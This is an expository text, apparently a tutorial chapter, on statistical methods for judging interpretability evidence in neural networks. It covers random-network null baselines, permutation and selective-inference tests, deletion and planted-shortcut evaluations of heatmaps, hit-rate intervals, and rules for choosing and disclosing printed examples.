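Correcting for multiple tests removes only one kind of estimation error, the lucky result among many attempts. The probe would succeed again on new reviews, because a film review's words partly reveal its sentiment and random layers pass on much of that information. More data would make the p-value smaller. The mistake is comparing the probe with guessing when the claim is about what BERT learned.

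Non-identifiability means that different explanations fit a system's behavior equally well, and it doesn't arise by chance either. Méloux and colleagues illustrate it with a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that includes only one of the units reproduces every output, whichever unit it is. Testing more inputs therefore can't decide between the two explanations, though changing the units one at a time can show that both contribute.

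They recommend using random networks as the comparison for claims about what a network learned. They trained probes on a pretrained BERT and on 100 randomly reset copies, this time with 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the pretrained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. The later layers showed a clear upward trend, so there may well be an effect that the test could not confirm. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

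In another test, probes estimated the coordinates of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the trained token vectors of Pythia-160M, and about 38% after these vectors had passed through random layers. The last layers of the trained model beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. So training added spatial information in the later layers, but a comparison with guessing would also have attributed to those layers the information already in the token vectors.

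### Repeating the search on every null model

A null comparison is misleading if the author searches for the best head in the real model but picks an arbitrary head in the random one. Suppose the best of BERT-base's 144 heads marks the right word in 12 of 50 sentences. If a random highlighter has a one-in-ten chance of marking the right word in each sentence, the probability that it gets at least 12 right is only 0.003. The probability that the best of 144 such highlighters does so is 0.37.

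The fair comparison repeats the whole procedure. The author could make 99 copies of BERT with random settings, run the same 50 sentences through each, search all 144 heads and record the best score. The p-value is then

p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

where B is the number of null runs and c is the number whose best score is at least as high as the real one. If 36 of the 99 copies have a head that reaches 12, p is 37/100, or 0.37.

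The 1s in the formula count the real run. If the trained model were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it would rank first 1% of the time. With 99 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/100, however strong the real result. A p-value of 0.001 requires 999 null runs.

Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this procedure doesn't require the author to count the options. It also replaces the assumed one-in-ten chance with a measured one. If random heads tend to mark the last word, and the right word often comes last, the null runs will score well too.

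The repetition has to include every choice that affects the result. An author who tried six attribution methods and printed the three clearest sentences must do the same for each null model. A program can do this if the choice follows a fixed rule, but an author who chose by eye would also have to look through the heatmaps of 99 random models.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) reports such a test on Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, some B and some C, and the model had to choose between two words, such as "various" and "successful". Changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the model's preference, and the researchers searched for a set of up to 12 heads responsible for the shift. When the symbols were in random order, switching off the selected heads removed about 87% of the effect, compared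 with about 7% for random heads from the same layers.

The random heads had not been chosen by a search, so the researchers also repeated the search itself. They paired each prompt containing 50 Bs with one containing 150. In each of 99 runs, they swapped the two labels in each pair with a probability of one half, then repeated the full selection, from the first ranking of the heads to the rule for when to stop adding more. None of these runs scored as high as the real one, which gives p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 runs.

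This test worked for only one of the four symbol orders. In the other three, such as all Bs first, every prompt with the same number of Bs is identical. That leaves one distinct pair to swap, but the test requires at least eight.

Li and colleagues conclude that the labels were not interchangeable, and they caution that other sets of heads might work just as well. The result may be even weaker evidence about the selected heads than this caution suggests, because the test score can't exceed the difference in output between the two kinds of prompt, and random swaps cancel most of that difference. The null runs would probably have scored low for any model that responds strongly to the number of Bs. The comparison with random heads is better evidence that these particular heads matter.

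### Correcting for selection by calculation

Selective inference corrects for the search without repeating it. It calculates a p-value using only the cases in which the procedure would have made the same selection. Suppose a program tests a region only if its score is above 2.4 or below −2.4, and scores follow the standard normal distribution when there is no effect. A score of 2.5 has an ordinary p-value of 0.012. But 76% of the regions that pass the threshold by chance score at least that far from zero, so the selective p-value is 0.76.

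In *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024) applied this to a transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. They computed its heatmaps with a form of attention rollout and tested whether the highlighted region differed from the rest of the image. For a scan without a tumour, an ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.000, as if the highlighted region were meaningful, while the selective p-value was 0.801. For a scan with a tumour, both p-values were 0.000.

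In simulations with images of pure noise, the ordinary test and a permutation test both produced too many false positives. The Bonferroni correction controlled false positives but detected real effects much less often than selective inference did.

Researchers are still finding new uses for the method. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) uses it to test parts of tissue images selected by attention, with a threshold fixed in advance or set using separate data. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the features in tabular data that rank highest on a Shapley-weighted score. Its p-values also account for the use of the data to choose one of the model's settings.

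Shiraishi and colleagues test whether the average brightness inside the highlighted region equals the average outside it, and *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) tests the same hypothesis for other image heatmaps. A small p-value is evidence that the region looks different, not that the model relied on it. The calculation also assumes that each pixel is a true value plus random noise with a known distribution, and the words of a sentence have no obvious equivalent of that noise.

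### What similar and different heatmaps can mean

A heatmap that stays much the same when the network is randomised isn't necessarily wrong, because a random network may still respond to the same parts of the input. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network can hardly respond to anything else, so correct heatmaps for the two networks may look alike. That similarity comes from the task, so it can't be used to judge the explanation method.

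They therefore created tasks in which the correct heatmaps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, which would be impossible without using the right object. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the earlier tests, highlighted the right object for each network and produced a visibly different heatmap for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that, with well-chosen tasks, randomisation tests may be too easy to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

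Randomising a network can also leave more of it intact than expected. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that if the lower layers ignore a feature of an image, such as the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above can't make that feature affect the output. Many networks, including transformers, also have connections that let information bypass layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of an image network with such connections, its outputs still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed partly the same.

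The opposite result, a heatmap that changes completely, does not prove that the heatmap is faithful. Binder and colleagues show that pure noise gets close to the best possible score on the usual test, because two noisy heatmaps have almost nothing in common. A program that ignored the input and used the model's settings only to seed a random number generator would also pass, because its heatmaps would differ for every model, even though they would explain none of them.

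Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring parts of an image in order of their scores and measuring the effect on the model's output. Guided backpropagation had done worst under randomisation, but on this test it and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the gradient methods. Blurring creates unnatural images, so this test is also flawed, but it comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The reversed ranking is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change under randomisation.

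A heatmap is less likely to pass a test by accident if the task has a known answer. For example, one could join a film review to a restaurant review and train a classifier to report only the sentiment of the film review. If the classifier is nearly always right, even when the two reviews disagree, a heatmap in which the darkest word is "delicious", from the restaurant review, is almost certainly wrong.

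## Replacing single examples with statistics over many inputs

The joined film and restaurant reviews have a known answer, but a heatmap of one such pair can only pass or fail. To find out how often an explanation method passes, a researcher has to repeat the test on many inputs. Counting the passes needs as much care as choosing an example, because an average over thousands of heatmaps can also mislead.

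### From a heatmap to a hit rate

Nobody can count how often "the heatmap highlights the right word" until someone has defined the terms. An author who wants to test this on film reviews could write down four things before drawing any heatmaps:

- Claim: in negative reviews, the word with the highest attribution score expresses dislike.
- Inputs: 100 reviews drawn at random from all the negative reviews in the test set.
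- Hit: the highest-scoring word is one that two people, who haven't seen the heatmap, both marked as expressing dislike.
- Baseline: the share of hits when a program picks a random word from each review.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend a similar standard for claims about neurons. They call the prediction that "we should find" neurons for a certain feature a weak hypothesis, because finding a few means little without knowing how many would turn up by chance. The claim that some heatmaps highlight the right word is weak for the same reason.

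Suppose 62 of the 100 reviews are hits. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different number, so the author should report an interval. A standard choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed hit rate, n is the number of inputs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 62 hits in 100, the interval runs from about 52% to 71%. Halving its width takes about four times as many inputs. With 248 hits in 400, it runs from 57% to 67%.

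A few perfect heatmaps are much weaker evidence. If a method's true hit rate is p, the probability that three random inputs are all hits is p³, which falls below 5% only when p is below about 0.37. Three hits out of three therefore can't rule out, at the 5% level, a method that fails more often than it succeeds.

| Random inputs, all of them hits | Hit rates ruled out at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 3 | below 37% |
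| 10 | below 74% |
| 30 | below 90% |
| 100 | below 97% |

These figures hold only for random samples, not for examples that an author picked.

The baseline matters as much as the interval. A hit rate of 62% would clearly beat random picks that are right 30% of the time, but a list of emotional words, which ignores the model, is harder to beat. Suppose the list hits on 58 of the same 100 reviews. The fair comparison uses only the reviews where the two methods differ, say ten where only the heatmap hits and six where only the list does. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 45% of the time, so the author has little evidence that the heatmap beats the list.

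*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) has a good format for such results. For 750 decisions that a language model made while reasoning, it lists each token class's share of the decisive tokens, its share of all the tokens considered, and the ratio of the two, called the lift. For example, if nouns made up 50% of the decisive tokens and 40% of all tokens, their lift would be only 1.25.

Statistics over many inputs can point to different conclusions depending on what is counted. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) prints an example heatmap for a probe that predicts a relation from a language model's internal vectors, then checks over many queries whether such probes simply react to telltale words. Between 47.5% and 49.1% of the positive attribution fell on words that supported the predicted relation, which might suggest that the probes do. But only 5.3% to 7.7%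 of the probes' errors showed a strong match between the attribution scores and the telltale words, so reacting to these words can readily explain only a few of the mistakes.

### Agreement with words that people marked

The most direct large-scale test compares heatmaps with human judgement. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. The tasks include rating film reviews, checking facts and answering commonsense questions.

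One of their measures is intersection over union (IOU), the same overlap that Zafar and colleagues computed for pairs of heatmaps, here between the words a method selects and the words people marked. If each set has four words and they share three, there are five words in all and the IOU is 3/5, or 0.6. A related measure, the F1 score, combines precision P (the share of selected words that people marked) with recall R (the share of marked words that the method selected):

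F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the example, both shares are 3/4, so F1 is 0.75.

Because attribution scores rank all the words instead of selecting a fixed set, DeYoung and colleagues lower the cut-off step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. A perfect ranking scores 1. The score of a random ranking depends on how many words people marked, and it can be surprisingly high. Attention weights beat random scores by far more on film reviews (0.417 against 0.259) than on the commonsense questions (0.606 against 0.594), even though their raw score was higher on the questions.

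Agreement with people measures only plausibility. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to involve the model.

### Deleting and keeping the top words

*ERASER* defines two such measures. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted answer for text x, and r the words with the highest scores:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a review being negative. The probability falls to 40% without the top five words and to 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.50, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the chosen words, and low sufficiency, because it depends on little else.

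Both depend on the number of words removed. DeYoung and colleagues therefore calculate them for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. Researchers call this kind of average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, the results were:

| Scores from | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
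|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. LIME did best on both deletion measures, although its agreement with people was barely above random. LIME has an advantage on the deletion measures because it also computes its scores by hiding words. An author who reported only one column could recommend either method.

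Random numbers have a positive comprehensiveness too, because removing any words tends to make a model less certain. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each heatmap's top 20% of words with 50 random sets of the same size. They keep only the chosen words and calculate how much of the model's confidence survives:

retention = (s(words kept) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

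Here, s is the model's score for its original answer. In the worked example, s is 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and 0.50 for an empty text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", s is 0.72, so these two words keep (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the full text's gain over the empty text. If that percentage is higher than the result for 46 of the 50 random word sets, the win rate is 92%.

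Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models and four English datasets, which makes 56 combinations. In 18 of them, about a third, the win rate was below 50%, so random words did better than the highlighted ones. Most of these failures were mild, with only two win rates below 40%, but the raw scores would have concealed them. In a separate comparison of explanations made of reasoning steps, their assessment differed from raw comprehensiveness in 44% of 120 cases, and in nearly all of those only the raw score was favourable.

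They also checked whether faithful heatmaps tend to be plausible. On sentence pairs with human-marked words, the correlation between win rate and agreement with people was below 0.04 in absolute value for each of three models. With about 400 inputs per model, they could easily have missed a small correlation, but not a strong one. Until someone finds a stronger link, researchers should report both agreement and deletion results rather than substitute one for the other.

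Deletion measures can also conflict with each other. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which the explanations that needed the fewest deletions to change a model's answer had the worst sufficiency. Deleting a highlighted phrase also removes more text than deleting a highlighted word, which can make comparisons between the two types of explanation unfair. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore adjusts the number of highlights so that each type removes the same number of tokens, then counts how often the prediction changes.

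Researchers can also compare every token's score with its measured effect, without choosing a cut-off. *RIFT* (2026) traces the strongest single route from each token through a language model to the answer. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effects of replacing the tokens. These correlations are substantial, but many individual colours could still be wrong.

### Unnatural text and unequal scales

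After deletion, the example above reads "gorgeous seductive", and the model may simply handle such fragments badly. One repair is to fill the gaps with words from other texts. Basu and Chakraborty did this after excluding words that would give away the answer, and some verdicts changed completely:

| Attention scores | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
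| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Replacement gave higher win rates for most models on long reviews, so it isn't simply the stricter test. The new words may also carry signals of their own. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both versions and treating the gap between them as uncertainty. The gap is negligible for Qwen, so the conclusion there is fairly safe. For Llama on sentence pairs, these numbers don't establish whether attention is faithful.

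A gentler test hides words at random, keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that an attribution method may look better at preserving the answer just because its scores are higher and so more words are kept. Suppose one method scores four words 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives the squares of these scores, 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. Both rank the words the same way, but the test keeps an average of 2 words for the first method and only 1.12 for the second.

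Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. At the same π, the two methods in the example become identical, as they should. With this correction, Huang and Chan's gradient-based method did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them.

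The remaining option is to change the model by training it on masked texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts a masking test as valid only if the model has seen texts masked in the same way during training. Such training removes the problem for models built with explanation in mind. Applied to an existing model, it produces a different model, and Basu and Chakraborty object that an auditor needs to know about the one in use.

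Deletion scores are also hard to compare between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that add up points for four features. One gives them 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 points, the other 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The correct explanation of each model is its list of points. Removing the features from most to least important lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For the second model the total drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies mainly on one feature.

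Real models differ even more. On one dataset, the best possible score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be excellent or poor. Edin and colleagues rescale each input's score between the worst and best that any removal order could achieve:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The words in a 12-word text can be ordered in 479 million ways, so for longer texts the researchers searched only the most promising orders. Rescaling the scores changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. The researchers found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared models without rescaling.

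### Planted shortcuts

Deletion tests estimate which words mattered. In a planted-shortcut test, researchers know the answer because they put it there. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this in four steps:

1. They copied some texts from a dataset, inserted artificial tokens at random positions, and set the label according to the tokens. In the simplest version, one token means "negative" and another means "positive", whatever the review says.
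2. They trained a classifier on the original texts and these altered copies together.
3. They checked that it used the shortcut. On new texts with planted tokens, the classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained only on the original texts were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.
4. They computed attribution scores and counted how often the planted tokens came out on top.

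The main measure is precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens that make up the shortcut:

precision@k = average over texts of (planted tokens among the k highest-scoring) / k

In a harder version, a token indicates the label only if another artificial token is also present, so a good heatmap has to highlight both. The table gives the precision for long film reviews with BERT and with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

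| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

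For the LSTM, gradient times input found the single shortcut token in every review, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut required two tokens. Someone who tested only the single-token shortcut would have trusted the method too much. For BERT, changing the baseline of integrated gradients raised its precision on the single-token shortcut from 0.28 to 0.99. The simple gradient scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, but averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm lowered its score to between 0.34 and 0.46.

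Precision doesn't show how far down the ranking a missed token is. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report the mean rank, the average number of top-ranked tokens a reader must go through to find all the planted ones. On comments labelled for toxicity, two versions of the gradient had similar precision for a two-token shortcut in the LSTM (0.56 and 0.60), but a reader would have to go through 13 tokens on average with one and 21 with the other.

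Each of these results comes from a single training run and involves artificial tokens that perfectly predict the label. A method that finds such tokens may still miss subtler evidence. *GECOBench* (2024) uses more natural sentences that differ only in gendered words such as "she" and "he". The task is to identify the gender, so the correct words are known without adding artificial tokens.

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, adapted the idea to language models that learn a rule from examples in a prompt. The example "aa" becoming "aaaa" is ambiguous because it fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters", while "vvv" becoming "vvvvv" is decisive because it fits only the first rule. They placed one decisive example at a random position among nine ambiguous ones and added up the attribution scores of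 the tokens in each example. A random ranking would put the decisive example first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time.

Across six models and 360 questions per task, removing one example at a time generally worked best, as expected, since the questions are designed to be unanswerable without the decisive example. Gradient size often beat integrated gradients and attention weights, but no method worked reliably across tasks and models. Some failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt. Ye and colleagues left out questions that a model answered incorrectly, so their hit rates don't measure how well the methods explain mistakes, which are often what a developer wants explained.

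### Word scores over a whole corpus

An author who claims that a model relies on certain words in general can collect each word's scores from thousands of texts. *TopEx* (2023) uses a formula of this kind:

G(w) = C(w) × Σ |s|

The sum adds up the scores s for every occurrence of word w. With C(w) = 1, the result is the plain total, which favours common words. If "the" occurs 10,000 times with a typical score size of 0.01, its total is 100, while "dreadful", with 50 occurrences of 0.6, totals only 30. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) describes this problem, in which small random scores for "the" add up. Setting C(w) to 1 divided by the number of occurrences gives averages of 0.01 and 0.6, which rank "dreadful" far above "the".

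Averages have the opposite weakness, because a word that occurs once with an unusually high score of 0.9 would rank above both. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) offers a compromise based on ranks. A word or phrase gets 1 point when it ranks first in a text, half a point when it ranks second, and so on. Its score is its total points divided by m + k, where m is the number of texts in which it ranks in the top k. With k = 5, a word ranked first three times and second twice scores 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.4, while a word ranked first in a single text scores 1 / (1 + 5) = 0.17.

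Signs cause a different problem. Suppose "unpredictable" scores +0.4 in half of the reviews that contain it, where it describes a plot, and −0.4 in the other half, where it describes the sound quality. Its average score is zero, the same as for a word the model ignores. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) sets out the two ways to combine n such scores:

absolute value of the average = |(1/n) Σ sᵢ|

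average of the absolute values = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ|

For "unpredictable", the average score is 0 and the average absolute score is 0.4. The paper concerns measurements over time, not text, and the zero is sometimes useful there because the goal is to find features with a consistent role. For a claim about which words a model uses, the zero is misleading. But the average absolute score can't show direction, and random noise makes it positive. Reporting both averages, along with the share of positive scores, avoids most of the confusion. If the signs are mixed, a histogram or a separate average for each context will often show why.

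In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain a transformer that reads brain activity from scalp electrodes. They trained each version five times. Some runs produced almost the same heatmap with the colours reversed, while the absolute values stayed stable. Averaging the signed heatmaps of such runs could have erased a pattern present in all of them.

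### Failures that an average hides

A method can have a high overall hit rate and still fail on every input of one kind. Suppose a method is right on all 900 ordinary reviews in a sample and wrong on all 100 that contain a negation such as "not good". Its overall hit rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 92%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not reveal that the errors all involve negation, and three randomly chosen heatmaps would all be right 73% of the time.

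In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences between texts about men and women. Two of their datasets contain pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man. They applied six attribution methods to four BERT-based models and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and scored the explanations on seven measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

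Every method showed significant differences between male and female sentences in some settings, and so did every measure. The differences remained in models trained only on gender-balanced data, so the researchers attribute them mainly to the explanation methods. An overall average would have hidden the differences, because better scores for one group offset worse scores for the other.

The usual fix is to report the hit rate separately for each group that matters, such as short and long texts, correct and incorrect predictions, or sentences with and without negation. The author should choose the groups in advance, because a search through dozens of groups will find a few with low hit rates by chance. Each group also needs enough inputs. If only ten reviews in a sample of 100 contain a negation, hits on all ten are still consistent with a true failure rate of 26%.

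## Rules for choosing and disclosing examples

A hit rate measures how often a pattern occurs, but it doesn't show what the pattern looks like, and it covers only patterns that somebody thought to count. Papers therefore still need examples, and they need to explain how those examples relate to all the inputs the author could have printed.

### What examples are good for

One heatmap can reveal a fault that test accuracy does not. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. But when they explained one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. They then counted how often "Posting" occurred and found it in 22% of the training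 posts, 99% of them about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of ordinary web pages about the two subjects.

It doesn't matter how they came across that post. The example told them what to count, and the count established the fault.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether examples help other people find a fault. They deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow that it had called a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing heatmaps of the same ten photos, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, so a second look at the photos may explain part of the change, but probably not most of it.

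Examples can also suggest hypotheses. When Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues examined heatmaps of models that predict emotional arousal from brain activity, they kept seeing a cluster of electrodes above the part of the brain that controls movement. The participants had reported their feelings with their thumbs, so the models might have detected thumb movements. But participants had also used their thumbs to report how positive they felt, and the cluster was missing from the heatmaps of models that predicted those reports. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore propose a link between arousal and readiness to move. They call it a candidate for further study and admit that inspecting heatmaps by eye is open to subjective bias.

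A single case can prove that a behaviour exists if the evidence is good. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". They found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model therefore planned ahead in this poem, though it may not do so in others.

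Teachers can simply use the clearest example they have, as long as nobody takes it for a typical result.

### Random draws and their limits

The simplest rule for claims about what a model usually does is to draw the examples at random and publish the seed so that others can repeat the draw. This stops the author from favouring inputs with attractive heatmaps. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether language models' written reasoning reflects how they reached their answers, used seed 103 for all its random choices, including data sampling.

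An author can still search for a good seed. If a method highlights the right word in half of all reviews, there is a one-in-eight chance that it will do so in all three randomly chosen reviews, so the author would need to try eight seeds on average. An author can rule this out by announcing that the seed will be a number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of next week's lottery.

Researchers can also choose examples in dataset order. *XU-RS* (2026), which traces a language model's uncertainty about an answer back to the words of the question, uses the first 100 test questions for each model in its main study. This prevents researchers from trying random seeds until they get a favorable sample, but the sample may be unrepresentative if the dataset is sorted. In a file arranged by subject, the first 100 questions might all be about anatomy.

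Random examples are often dull, and a few of them can easily miss a rare problem. If a method fails on 10% of inputs, five random heatmaps will include no failure 59% of the time. Murphy and Shrestha caption one figure "a random selection" but call the heatmaps "representative" in the text. A handful of random images may not be representative. Their statistics over 1,000 images, with 95% intervals, are much better evidence of what is typical.

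A random sample also represents only the inputs it was drawn from. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) drew 100 images at random from those that two networks had classified with high confidence. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares the explanations of text classifiers that differ only in their training seed, using texts to which all the compared models give the same label. This filter is sensible because explanations of different labels are expected to differ, but it excludes ambiguous texts, where the explanations might differ most. Readers can take such filters into account only if the paper states them.

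Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups and draws some from each. Murphy and Shrestha did this for their statistics, taking one image from each of 1,000 classes. For a text classifier, the groups might be correct and incorrect predictions. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, about half of all random draws of three heatmaps will include none of its mistakes, while a stratified draw always includes at least one.

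The drawback is that the figure no longer matches the proportions in the data. For the classifier whose hit rate was 90% on correct predictions and 30% on incorrect ones, an equal mix would suggest an overall hit rate of 60% instead of 78%. The author should therefore print each group's share of the data beside its heatmaps.

### Ranking the heatmaps

If every heatmap has a score, such as the drop in the model's confidence after someone deletes the highlighted words, an author can print the best, median and worst cases. This prevents the author from hiding the failures, but the best and worst cases depend heavily on the number of inputs. A highlighter that marks one of ten words at random will almost certainly produce a perfect heatmap among 100 sentences, and a very good method can produce a terrible one among 10,000.

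The median is more stable, but readers learn little from it if each heatmap is either right or wrong, because the median heatmap is right whether 51% or 99% of the heatmaps are.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, developed a more informative approach for images, called AggAtt. They arranged four images in a two-by-two grid and had each attribution method explain the class of the image in the top left. They scored each heatmap by how much of its positive attribution fell in the correct cell:

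L = positive attribution in the correct cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

An evenly coloured heatmap scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. Rao and colleagues ranked the heatmaps by this score and divided them into six groups:

| Position in the ranking | Heatmaps in the group, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Top 2% | 40 |
| 2–5% | 60 |
| 5–50% | 900 |
| 50–95% | 900 |
| 95–98% | 60 |
| Bottom 2% | 40 |

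They averaged the heatmaps in each group and printed the six averages in a row. Next to the averages, they showed individual examples from the best and worst groups, always choosing the group's median heatmap. The groups at the ends are small because the methods behaved consistently on most inputs and deviated mainly at the extremes.

The averages showed patterns that a few examples could have missed. RISE, which hides random parts of an image, produced good heatmaps for about half the inputs and noisy ones for the rest. Every method Rao and colleagues compared on ordinary grids did poorly on some inputs.

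Some of these apparent failures may be faithful explanations, though. If two cells contain similar dogs, the model may use both when it scores one breed, and a heatmap that colours both would be correct. To rule this out, Rao and colleagues also built networks in which the other cells couldn't affect the output, so any colour outside the correct cell must be wrong.

Rankings also need a rule for ties, because otherwise the author can choose among many tied heatmaps. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), which extends this work, breaks ties by ranking the heatmap with more attribution in the correct cell first. It also uses one scale for all the averages of a method, so readers can compare their strength.

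Averaging heatmaps makes no sense for ordinary text, since the fifth word of one review doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another. But an author could adapt the idea to the joined film and restaurant reviews, where only the film review should affect the verdict. L would be the share of positive attribution that falls on the film review. The author could rank thousands of such pairs by L, report the average L for each of the six groups and print the median pair from each.

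An evenly coloured heatmap would score 0.6 if the film review made up 60% of the words, so the author would have to report the lengths too. The score also doesn't measure whether the heatmap highlights the right words within the film review. Rao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for the cells of their grids.

### Choosing a varied set

Six heatmaps from different parts of a ranking may still all highlight the same few words. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to give someone with limited time as broad a view of a model as possible, so they developed SP-LIME, which chooses a varied set of examples. It explains every available input with LIME and gives each word j an overall importance:

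Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

Wᵢⱼ is the score of word j in input i. SP-LIME then looks for a set V of at most B inputs with the highest coverage:

c(V) = sum of Iⱼ over all words j that have a non-zero score in at least one input in V

A word counts only once, however many of the chosen inputs contain it, so a second example with the same important words adds nothing. Suppose that there are five reviews, and every word in an explanation has a score of 1:

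| Review | Words in its explanation |
|---|---|
| A | dull, waste |
| B | dull, waste, plot |
| C | dull, plot |
| D | charming |
| E | dull |

"Dull" occurs in four explanations, so its importance is √4 = 2. "Waste" and "plot" each have an importance of √2, or about 1.41, and "charming" has an importance of 1. With room for two reviews, SP-LIME first picks B, which covers 2 + √2 + √2 ≈ 4.83. A, C and E would add nothing, so it then picks D.

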